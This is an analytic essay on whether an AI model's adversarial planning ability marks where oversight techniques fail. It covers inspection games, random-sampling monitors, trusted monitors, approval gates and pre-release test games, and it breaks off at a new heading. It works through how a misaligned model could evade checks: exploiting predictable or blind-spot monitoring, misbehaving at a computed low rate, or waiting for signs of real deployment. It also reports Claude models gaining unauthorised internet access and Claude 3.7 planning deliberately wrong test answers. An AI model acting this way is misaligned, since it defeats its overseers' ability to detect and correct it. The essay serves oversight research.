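# Measuring adversarial planning ability as a threshold for oversight failure

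## What adversarial planning is and why it may limit oversight

Overseeing an AI model means checking what it does and stopping or correcting it when it does something wrong. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system. Developers monitor a model's actions while it works, test its behaviour before release, and have teams attack it to find failures (red-teaming). In research settings, they also have two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge (debate). An oversight failure occurs when the overseer misses, or cannot stop, conduct that oversight was meant to prevent.

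Adversarial planning means planning to reach a goal while an opponent tries to prevent it and adapts. Generals, poker players, burglars and fraud investigators all do it. It matters for oversight because a model that pursued something its overseer wanted to prevent would be planning against that overseer, and many oversight techniques work only while the model is the weaker planner. If that is right, it would help to have a threshold for the measured ability at which people should stop relying on a given technique by itself. Nobody has yet settled whether such a threshold can be set. Techniques differ considerably in how much they depend on the overseer's skill, and a few hardly depend on it at all.

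### A dishonest employee and an auditor

Suppose an employee pads expense claims and an auditor reads some of the claims each month. Adversarial planning starts when the employee considers which claims the auditor reads. Writing one plausible false claim doesn't require it. If the auditor reads the largest claims, the employee keeps every claim small. The auditor notices more small claims and starts adding up each person's total, so the employee gets a colleague to submit some of them. Each now acts on a prediction of what the other will do next, and the fraud lasts as long as the employee can anticipate and avoid the auditor's checks.

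The auditor, as overseer, also has to plan. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) is mainly about military planning but names financial fraud detection as another use. It divides the problem into recognising the opponent's intentions and plans, discovering deceptions, and forming a strategy that allows for countermoves. Timing makes this harder. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022), a study of software agents that try to block one another, shows that a blocking agent cannot solve some tasks if it waits to act until it has inferred its opponent's goal. Its remedy is to act before the goal is certain. An auditor who waits to be sure of fraud before opening an investigation may likewise start after the money is gone.

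A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, applied nearly the same example to AI. An employer might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system if the employer can trust only the human to be incapable of hacking the accounts. Part of the employer's confidence in the human rests on what the human cannot do. That part is lost as an accountant's ability grows, even if the accountant's character stays the same.

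### Skills and traits that are easy to confuse with it

A prominent measure of how well AI models carry out long tasks doesn't test them against an opponent. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's horizon is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a human eight hours or more. A model needs to plan to finish an eight-hour task, but nobody is trying to make it fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed the metric, lists dealing with other agents among the features that distinguish realistic tasks from the test suite, and treats it as doubtful whether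 the rapid gains carry over to realistic tasks.

A planner that does well without opposition can fail under even slight opposition. *Adversarial Plannning* (Vie and Chan, 2022) describes attacks on two widely used planning programs, of the general type that finds routes for autonomous vehicles. Removing a single action raised the cost of the first program's plans in 66.9% of cases, and removing three made 70% of the problems from an international planning competition unsolvable for the second. These programs are not language models, so the percentages should not be applied to language models.

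Expert readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a plan for deep adversarial thinking when it isn't. Kott and Ownby describe a test of CADET, a US Army planning program, in which nine military officers graded battle plans without knowing whether the program or human staff had produced them. The program's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the humans' 4.4, an insignificant difference. The judges never felt that the program neglected the enemy, and its plans seemed to parry enemy actions several moves ahead. But CADET had no look-ahead and did not reason about deception. It applied expert-written rules that attach a likely enemy reaction to each action and a counteraction to each reaction. The officers were judging plans that had never been tried against an adversary, which is a reason to measure the skill in play against opponents who respond.

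Persuasion is also a different skill from adversarial planning. An employee might talk the auditor out of looking but have no plan for what happens if the auditor looks anyway. Nick Bostrom separated the two skills in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives his list of abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. It lists "strategizing", which covers achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition, separately from social manipulation and hacking. The boundary is not sharp, since a plan may well include some persuasion. But persuasion is much harder to score than chess. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars and subhuman at getting them to join a monastery.

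Awareness of being tested is also distinct from adversarial planning ability. If employees learned that this month's claims were a trap laid by the auditor, only some could build a scheme on that information. Similarly, a model might recognise a test and carry on as before, or plan very well but fail to notice the test. The combination troubles an overseer because a model needs both awareness and planning ability to behave well only when its behaviour affects a test result.

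Finally, a high score for adversarial planning is no evidence that a model will try to resist its overseer. A gifted chess player has no special wish to defraud an employer, and many people who do want to commit fraud are bad at it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the point more generally. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, states the thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are largely independent of an agent's final goals and do not determine them. The score bears on whether oversight would hold if the model did resist. Asking this lets overseers judge a safeguard without first having to establish the model's intentions.

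### Matching pennies, and when skill stops mattering

The better planner does not always win, as the small game of matching pennies shows. Two players, a guesser and a hider, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them together. If the pennies match, the guesser wins a penny from the hider. If they differ, the hider wins a penny from the guesser. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

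A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that can arise, and the rule may involve chance. Suppose the hider shows heads with probability *p* and the guesser chooses heads with probability *q*. The guesser's average winnings per round are then

(2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1) pennies.

If the hider shows heads 60% of the time, the guesser does best by choosing heads every time, which earns an average of 0.2 pennies a round. This is the guesser's best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. But the hider can beat a guesser who always chooses heads by switching to tails, and then the guesser should switch as well. The switching stops when both play heads and tails with equal probability, because neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. Strategies with that property make up equilibrium play.

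If the hider tosses a fair coin, *p* is one half and the first bracket in the formula is zero, so the guesser wins nothing on average, whatever *q* is. The guesser's skill makes no difference. In any two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play likewise guarantees a fixed value against every opponent.

Skill matters a great deal when players choose for themselves instead of flipping a coin, because people fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, built relay machines that played matching pennies by predicting their opponents. Hagelbarger's machine kept a separate memory for each of eight situations, defined by whether it had won or lost each of its last two plays and whether it had repeated or switched its choice between them. Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and beat Hagelbarger's by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and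 colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and got almost the same margin, averaging 55.8 to 44.2 over 100 plays. They then wrote a program that searches the whole history of a game for repeated patterns, and it beat Shannon's by an average of 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 plays. Each machine lost to the next, but a fair coin would break even with all three.

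Tossing a coin protects the hider only within limits. The hider wins nothing on average, even against a guesser who always chooses heads and would be easy to beat. The guaranteed result may also be too poor to accept. Breaking even is fine when playing for pennies, but stopping only half of all thefts would not be good enough for a bank. And the guarantee covers only the game as written. If the guesser can see the coin before choosing, the game has changed and cleverness matters again.

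A planner also has to carry out the strategy, and language models have trouble with this. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the prompt called for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes, the models worked out the right mixture but did not follow it.

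Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found much the same in six newer models. In Foster's game, one player gets a special prize for matching on a particular option, and the experimenter keeps increasing that prize. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each option half the time and only the opponent should shift, because each side mixes so that the other can't gain by favoring either option. When they reasoned before answering, all six models favored the prize option instead. When the prize was largest, they picked it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for human subjects in an earlier experiment. Several models computed the equilibrium but still settled on a single option.

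A random number generator helped, but only when the models used it. Even with one available, four of the six models still let a well-informed opponent earn about 4 to 14% more than equilibrium play would have allowed. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, Foster could not distinguish the opponent's gain from zero. The study did not cover the strongest models available, so it is weak evidence about them. Still, anyone who uses a language model as an overseer, for example to inspect another model's work at random, should use an actual random number generator to choose what to check instead of simply telling the overseer to check at random.

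### Three kinds of guarantee

An overseer who says a technique "works" may be making any of three claims, which are affected very differently as the model gets better at planning.

A **no-opponent guarantee** assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the check. Suppose the auditor's software catches 99% of the arithmetic errors in a large set of honest claims. That rate does not apply to fraud, because someone committing fraud can look for gaps in the software. The planning programs that Vie and Chan attacked had a guarantee of this kind. Voiding such a guarantee may take as little skill as the employee's decision to keep every claim small.

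A **tried-opponent guarantee** assumes an opponent no better than those the overseer has already faced. The auditor's firm might hire former fraudsters to slip false claims past the audit, and find that they all fail. Their failure is evidence about fraudsters with similar skill, time and tools. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) similarly notes that some earlier methods used in planning software are optimal only against a specific class of opponents, whereas an unknown adversary may have any level of sophistication. The guarantee can lapse unnoticed when a more skilful attacker arrives, because the record of failed attacks stays the same.

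An **any-opponent guarantee** holds however well the other side plans. Flipping a fair coin in matching pennies gives one. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the rules: which moves are possible, who can see what, and how bad each outcome is. For example, an auditor who draws files at random assumes that employees can't find out which files were drawn, and so should guard the list. If an employee bribes a clerk to reveal it, the guarantee fails because that assumption is false, not because the employee out-planned the random draw.

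A threshold for planning ability makes most sense for tried-opponent guarantees, because the overseer needs to know whether the model is still within the range of opponents already tried. That comparison requires a common scale, perhaps like chess's Elo ratings. A no-opponent guarantee is unsafe against even a mediocre adversary, so a high threshold would make oversight look safer than it is. An any-opponent guarantee needs no threshold while its assumptions hold, although a cleverer model might be better at finding ways to break them.

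### The proposal to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents

The idea that strategic skill becomes dangerous above some threshold is older than current AI models. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counted an ability such as strategizing as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an early 2025 post by benwr on the forum LessWrong, set a much lower threshold. The post argued that the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, leave open which capabilities matter, and proposed focusing on "strategically superhuman" AI agents, meaning those "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action".

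Benwr listed at least three components of this ability in present conditions:

- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, among them persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- robust planning and acquisition of resources over years, with plans that adjust as situations change.

This set of abilities is broader than adversarial planning, which overlaps mainly with the last item and draws on the first. Other abilities are not relevant here. As benwr pointed out, an AI system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube is no safer for it, since it can pay or persuade a person who can.

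Benwr argues that existential risks from AI will come no sooner than agents that match humans strategically, and will likely follow soon after. To build such agents safely, people would need either to give them goals compatible with human interests or to model and enforce limits on their capabilities, more and more accurately as the agents improve. A commenter on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* later suggested another way, which is to build agents that know they are uncertain about their objective and therefore defer to people. The post is a conceptual argument without tests or data. Benwr admitted that the concept was as vague as the milestones it was meant to replace, and wanted to make it more precise. Some AI developers had already published their own capability levels by then, but benwr's threshold is attractive because it starts from the contest between the AI and the people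 trying to stop it.

One reply was that if people have AI help of their own, the standard for "superhuman" rises, and AI agents might never meet it, however powerful they become. Benwr thought this was possible in principle but did not put much hope in it, because an AI agent could adopt many of the same aids. Tools that work only on human bodies, such as brain–computer interfaces, would be an exception.

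Another commenter argued that humanity would surely not yet have lost if a small agent with bad goals, no enforced limits and very little money were running on a laptop. Benwr replied that the definition already covers this case because strategic action depends on circumstances, so an agent without the resources to rival the most capable human groups is not strategically superhuman, however well it reasons. The commenter still doubted that even those groups can do much without resources, but agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and, say, $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

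Both objections matter more for oversight than for existential risk. The overseer of a deployed model is rarely the best group of humans. It may be a cheaper model or a single tired reviewer, so an oversight technique could fail long before any agent meets benwr's definition. The model should therefore be compared with its actual overseer, including any AI help the overseer has. But a model may also out-plan its overseer and still achieve little, as in the laptop example, if it has no money, network access or authority to act. A planning score doesn't measure these permissions, so the risk from a model can rise while its score stays the same, for example when someone gives it the company's bank details.

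## Monitoring and restrictions on deployed models

A company that deploys an AI model can monitor its actions and restrict what it can do. Reviewing every action closely is rarely practical, since a model that writes software or pays invoices may take thousands a day, so the company checks a sample or has a second model read them all. It blocks the most dangerous actions or requires a person to approve them. How much these safeguards depend on the model being a poor planner is partly a mathematical question, which game theorists studied for inspections of missile sites and train tickets long before AI models needed inspecting.

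### Inspection games

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation posed the basic problem in 1962 while studying arms control. An inspector has fewer visits than there are days on which a state might break a treaty, and must decide when to use them. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler who makes at most one illegal run. The smuggler sees each inspection as it happens and knows how many remain, so he can wait until the inspector has none left.

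Suppose there are three days and one inspection, and the smuggler gains 1 from an unseen run and loses 1 if the inspector catches him. The inspector's best schedule follows from a formula that von Stengel (2014) proved for a more general game in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspector should use the inspection on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/3 if it is still unused, and otherwise on the third. The inspection then has a 1/4 chance of falling on the first day, 1/4 on the second and 1/2 on the third. A smuggler who goes on the first day earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average. A smuggler who waits until he has seen the inspection, and stays at home if it hasn't happened before the last day, gets a safe run half the time, so he also earns 1/2 on average, and no other plan earns more.

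This guarantee holds against any opponent, but it isn't very comforting. The smuggler can't earn more than 1/2 however well he plans, which is still half of what he would earn without an inspector.

Von Stengel's version lets the violator break the rules several times, with a different reward each time. In a series of thefts of nuclear material, for instance, the most valuable may be the one that completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the other side intends, so the inspector doesn't have to guess the violator's plan or know whether earlier violations succeeded. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. An overseer who shuts a model down on first catching it, and imposes no further penalty, meets this condition because the proportion is zero. In that case the best schedule is also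 the simplest, with every possible set of inspection days equally likely.

An inspector can publish its inspection probabilities and commit to them, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) discusses as "leadership". This helps the inspector when a caught violation is bad for both sides, for example because it shows that a treaty has failed to deter. Von Stengel shows that the other side then obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks them once they run out. Security games apply the same idea to guards and patrols. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. An AI overseer could likewise publish its checking rate, provided it keeps the result of each random draw secret.

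### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a violator gains *g* from a violation that nobody sees and loses *c* if an inspector catches it. The inspector checks with probability *q*, and a check always recognises a violation. The violator's average return is

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *c*.

The average gain from a violation falls to zero when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *c*), and at any higher rate the violation loses money on average. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state considering whether to break an arms control treaty. Suppose a false expense claim brings the employee $1,000 and getting caught costs $19,000 in lost wages. The auditor then has to check at least 5% of claims, or half of them if getting caught costs only $1,000.

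Avenhaus also applied the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the inspection rate roughly matched the formula. In the model, fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that the checks weren't purely random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, which didn't require exceptional planning ability.

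False alarms make deterrence harder to sustain. If everyone complies, checks turn up nothing except false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop checking, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector publicly commit to checking every time and announce the false alarm rate it will accept. A company whose monitoring has found nothing for six months may be similarly tempted to stop.

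It is doubtful whether deterrence works on AI models, since it requires that a model lose something when its overseer catches it. A model with a long-term goal might lose the chance to pursue it if the company shut the model down. But a model that expects the company to replace it next week has little to lose, so *c* is close to zero and the necessary checking rate is close to 100%. Nobody knows how to measure *g* or *c* for a model, so overseers have good reason to work with the chance of catching violations instead, which they can calculate without knowing what the model wants.

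### Checking one action in twenty

Suppose an overseer checks each of a model's actions independently with probability 5%, and a check always recognises wrongdoing. One bad action goes unseen 95% of the time. The probability that all bad actions go unseen falls to about 60% for ten actions (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% for fifty (0.95⁵⁰). Skill at scheduling doesn't help the model, because the random draws don't depend on whether it bunches its bad actions together or spreads them over a year. It can improve its odds only by taking fewer bad actions, which is part of what the overseer wants.

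If a check detects only one bad action in five, the chance of catching any given bad action drops from 5% to 1%, and all fifty bad actions go undetected about 60% of the time. An overseer with a weak checker might do better to have it check every action, as the last row of this table shows.

| Oversight | One bad action goes unseen | Ten all go unseen | Fifty all go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 5% of actions, recognises every bad one | 95% | about 60% | about 8% |
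| Checks 5% of actions, recognises one bad one in five | 99% | about 90% | about 60% |
| Checks every action, recognises one bad one in five | 80% | about 11% | about 0.001% |

The last two rows assume that each check has the same independent chance of success. But a checker might always recognise one kind of bad action and never recognise four others. With 5% checking, a model that picked one of the five kinds at random and stuck to it would get fifty bad actions through about 82% of the time, rather than 60%. If the model knew which kind the checker recognised, it could avoid that kind, and even checking every action would never catch it. The assumption about planning skill therefore matters here, because a better planner can't predict which actions will be drawn for checking, but it can usually better predict what the checker will miss.

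A model can also plan around predictable checks, as the employee did in the audit. For example, the overseer might always examine the largest payments, or examine everything on Mondays. If the overseer is a language model that picks its own checks without a random number generator, the monitored model can plan around its habits too.

The figures are not very reassuring when a single act is enough to do the harm. Checking 5% of actions misses 95% of such acts, and a check made afterwards may catch the act too late. Avenhaus's model of interim inspections, in which a violator's gain grows with the time until detection, suits harms that build up slowly, such as the theft of material from a nuclear plant. When an action would do its harm immediately, such as deleting a company's only backup, the overseer has to step in before the model acts.

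An overseer can also be wrong about which actions it is checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of the models' work) in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The search left out another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, so the effective checking rate for that set was zero. One of those transcripts contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, so the first search missed one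 even though no model was trying to evade it.

### Trusted monitors

A company that wants to review every action a deployed model takes will probably need another model to do it. The strongest model available is the most likely to understand what it reads, but it may also be the model under suspicion, and a second copy might share any bad aims the first has. Developers can instead use a trusted monitor, a model they judge too weak to pose a serious danger itself.

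The developer trusts the monitor because it believes the monitor is not able to do much harm, alone or with the model it watches, even if the monitor also has bad aims. The employer in the AI Impacts example had a similar reason to prefer a human accountant who couldn't hack the accounts.

A monitor trusted because it is too weak to be dangerous also tends to be worse at recognising sophisticated plans. As developers build stronger models, the level of ability below which a model counts as too weak to be dangerous stays roughly the same, so the capability gap (the difference in measured ability between the model and its overseer) widens. Developers can narrow the gap by using a stronger monitor if they have another reason to trust it, such as good evidence about its aims.

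A monitor can still catch a model that plans much better than it does, because checking can be much easier than planning. An auditor who adds up the receipts will find a missing $10,000 even if a far cleverer person took it. Similarly, a weak model can detect that a strong one has opened a file its task didn't require. Detection is harder when each step looks reasonable and only the whole sequence does harm. How much the gap in ability matters therefore depends on the task, and can't be determined from the monitor's overall score on a capability test.

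False alarms also limit the monitor. If a model takes 100,000 harmless actions in a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people have 1,000 false alarms to review. The company can make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers its chance of catching real wrongdoing, or it can hand the alarms to another model, which again raises the question of whether that model can be trusted.

The claim that a monitor is weak also needs testing. Scores on ordinary tasks may not reflect how well a model deceives or cooperates in secret, which is one reason researchers are interested in hidden-role games, where players conceal whose side they are on.

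### Permissions and human approval

Unlike monitoring, permissions don't require anyone to recognise a bad action. If a model has no password for the payments system, it can't send a payment, whether or not the payment would look suspicious. This is an any-opponent guarantee as long as the restriction works as written. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore needed no planning skill to get online.

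A model that is good at finding software flaws may be able to break even a correctly configured restriction. The effectiveness of permissions therefore depends on the limits of the model's ability, although hacking skill matters more here than the ability to predict an overseer. Permissions also cover only what the model does directly. A model that can't change a company's software may still write code that an employee installs. Strict permissions can also prevent useful work, such as bookkeeping, which requires access to the company's accounts.

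When a human must approve every dangerous action, a model can't evade oversight by choosing when to act, because the person sees each such action before it happens. Oversight then depends on whether that person can recognize a harmful request. An engineer can judge a request to delete a folder fairly easily, but may have little idea what a 3,000-line program will do. Approval is most useful when the approver can easily see what an action will do, and becomes less useful as requests grow too complex or too numerous to read.

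Some designs let the model decide when to ask for approval. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a setting in which an AI agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action or stop the agent only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent can't make the human worse off. The main condition is that the two sides' incentives share a component, which rises by the same amount whenever either side gains by changing its own behaviour.

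In Overman and Bayati's simplest experiment, an agent crosses a grid with patches of lava that appeared after its training. The simulated human knows nothing about the agent's goal and, when it steps in, picks at random among moves that avoid the lava. The pair still learn to reach the goal without any safety violations. The human is plainly the worse planner, but this doesn't matter because the agent learns to ask for help near danger. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations when two language models play the roles on more realistic tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock.

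They say explicitly that the design addresses "passive" loss of control, in which people trust an agent too much or can't keep up with its decisions. In "active" loss of control, an agent deliberately subverts human command, and it could choose not to ask. The result is therefore encouraging for the oversight of cooperative agents that are more capable than their overseers. But the design can't protect against an agent that is working against its overseer unless a permission blocks the action until a human approves it.

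### What current monitoring relies on

In practice, monitors often see more than a list of actions. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a study of the properties of today's models that make oversight possible. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's summary of the study, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, along with a literature review and the institute's own analysis. The study divides the places where an overseer can look into four "oversight surfaces":

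- internal activations, the traces of a model's internal computations
- chain-of-thought, the text in which a model reasons its way through a task
- external actions
- communication between AI systems.

Access to a model's honest chain-of-thought can make up for a large difference in planning skill between the model and a weaker monitor. If the model writes its plan down before acting, the monitor only has to read it. A monitor without that access has to infer the plan from the model's actions, which gets harder as the model gets better at planning.

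AISI concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate. The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Some involve more capable models, which are already getting better at recognising tests. Others, such as a switch to designs that reason in hidden internal states, could weaken monitoring even if the models planned no better. A threshold based only on planning scores would miss such a change. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of the degradation could go unnoticed.

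The experts disagreed about whether designs with hidden reasoning will become dominant. They also disagreed about how far developers can rely on monitoring a model's actions and on safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions, and whether developers will also need stronger evidence before deployment that the model's aims are good. They differed on the value of staged scenarios meant to tempt a model into misbehaving, and on whether models trained to be honest and transparent will stay that way in real use. These are informed opinions about where oversight is heading. The study doesn't report measured failure rates, and it would be a mistake to read its twenty-odd pathways as predictions.

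### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains such an argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' aims and the safeguards around them. The company considers it likely that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that is present across all contexts, where the overseer would most need safeguards that work against a determined opponent.

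Anthropic acknowledges among the argument's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded summary published the day after the report itself, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

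METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good aims into the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

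Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Even so, the review is a rare case of outside reviewers stating openly that confidence in a deployed system rests mostly on what the system can't do. Their agreement applies to the models of summer 2026 and gives little assurance about more capable successors, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard unchanged.

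An argument like this needs a reliable way to tell when capabilities are no longer limited enough. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a related measurement for AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Evaluators must also decide which abilities to measure. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its evidence included the model's time horizon, which is measured on software tasks without an opponent.

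## Behavioural tests and red-teaming before release

Before releasing a model, the developer can't monitor real use and has to predict how the model will behave. The developer can give it sample tasks and watch for bad behaviour, or have a red team search for inputs that cause such behaviour. Either way, the developer assumes that the model will act in use much as it did in testing. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Engineers planned that deception, but a model that can plan might devise and carry out its own.

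### The evaluation game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) models the problem as a game. A company has built a coding assistant and worries that it may deliberately write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none reveals a hole. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. At the start, the company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is aligned and always writes secure code, or that it is misaligned and wants to write insecure code once it is in use.

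A misaligned assistant that doesn't plan might write insecure code at random on 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If an aligned assistant always passes, and the two kinds were equally likely before testing, then the odds that an assistant with a clean run is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. This is a very good guarantee, but it holds only if the assistant isn't planning to get past the tests.

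If the assistant plans and can tell tests from real use, it writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code in all 10,000 real uses. An aligned assistant would also pass every test, so the company can't learn from the tests which kind it has, even if it runs a million of them. The tests still show that the assistant can write secure code, which is useful if the company is worried only about incompetence.

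Now take an assistant that plans but can't tell tests from use. It must also have no memory of earlier tasks, or it could simply count to 1,000 and then start. All it can choose is a probability *p* of writing insecure code on any given task. If it gains 1 from each insecure program in real use and nothing from anything else, its average gain is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*.

The first factor is the chance of passing all the tests, which falls as *p* rises. The second is the number of harmful acts after release. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *p* = 1,000*p*, so the best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, or about one task in a thousand. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, and commits about ten harmful acts if it passes.

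In this case, a clean run lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27% (0.37 divided by 1.37). More importantly, the average harm, including the times the company catches the assistant, can't exceed about 3.7 acts whatever *p* the assistant picks. This is an any-opponent guarantee, because a cleverer planner would only arrive at the same *p*. With ten times as many tests, the assistant would still pass about 37% of the time, but its best rate would be so low that it would commit about one harmful act instead of ten.

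The result depends on what the assistant gains from behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues give a general formula in which the assistant values each harmless task it does in real use, perhaps because being in use serves some other aim. If a harmless task is worth even a thousandth as much to it as a harmful one, the formula implies that the assistant does best never to misbehave, because release is too valuable to risk. Nobody knows these values for a real model.

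### Partial recognition

Real models probably fall between the extremes. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning by Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which had read that a high biology score would prevent its release. It planned some wrong answers, then concluded that it was probably facing a test of its ethics and gave the right ones. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that small differences in formatting, available tools or prompt structure can reveal whether a model is being tested, and that in the worst case a model can combine weak cues to recognise tests reliably.

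In the simplest version of the game with partial recognition, each task either carries an unmistakable sign of whether it comes from a test or from real use, or gives no information about its source. Whether the signs appear in the tests or in real use matters a great deal.

Suppose the assistant can recognise 90% of the tests but cannot tell the rest from real tasks. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so it effectively faces only 100 tests. Its best rate of harm on everything else rises to about 1%, and it commits about 100 harmful acts if it passes, though adding tests still helps.

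Suppose instead that the tests look exactly like ordinary work, but 1% of real tasks contain a sign that no tester could have faked. The assistant's best plan is now to cause harm only when it sees such a sign and to behave perfectly otherwise. It always passes the tests and then commits about 100 harmful acts, and adding more tests doesn't change this. With 1,000 tests, waiting for a sign becomes the best plan once signs appear in more than about one in a thousand real tasks.

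| The misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses if it passes | Effect of doubling the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't plan, errs on 1% of tasks | 0.004% | about 100 | almost never passes |
| Plans, always tells tests from use | 100% | 10,000 | none |
| Plans, can't tell them apart | 37% | about 10 | halves the harmful acts |
| Plans, recognises 90% of tests | 37% | about 100 | halves the harmful acts |
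| Plans, recognises 1% of real uses | 100% | about 100 | none |

The last row is the most worrying, because a developer could spend years making its tests more realistic without changing it. There is also a reason to expect it of powerful models, which don't have to find a mistake in a test if they can estimate what the situation would have cost to stage. Anyone can type a question offering control of a missile system, but a decade of consistent company records, with customers who answer their email, would be very expensive to fake. The jobs in which a model could do most harm tend to involve that kind of detail. This is an informal argument, and nobody has measured how the cost of a convincing test grows with the difficulty of the task. Developers can keep the cost down by testing models on work the models already do. For example, an AI company that uses models to write its code can build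 a realistic coding test much more cheaply than an outsider can.

A developer that measured only planning would miss a model's ability to recognise tests. It might also miss cases in which a model behaves differently under test without planning to. Kovařík and colleagues recall an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers tried to keep out fast replicators by checking replication rates during particular episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those. Training could in principle shape a model in the same way, by removing bad behaviour only where the developer looks. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), named after the kind of software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, also makes this point. It concludes that evaluators should now assume some probability that a model is trying to detect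 the test.

### Harm that testers don't recognise

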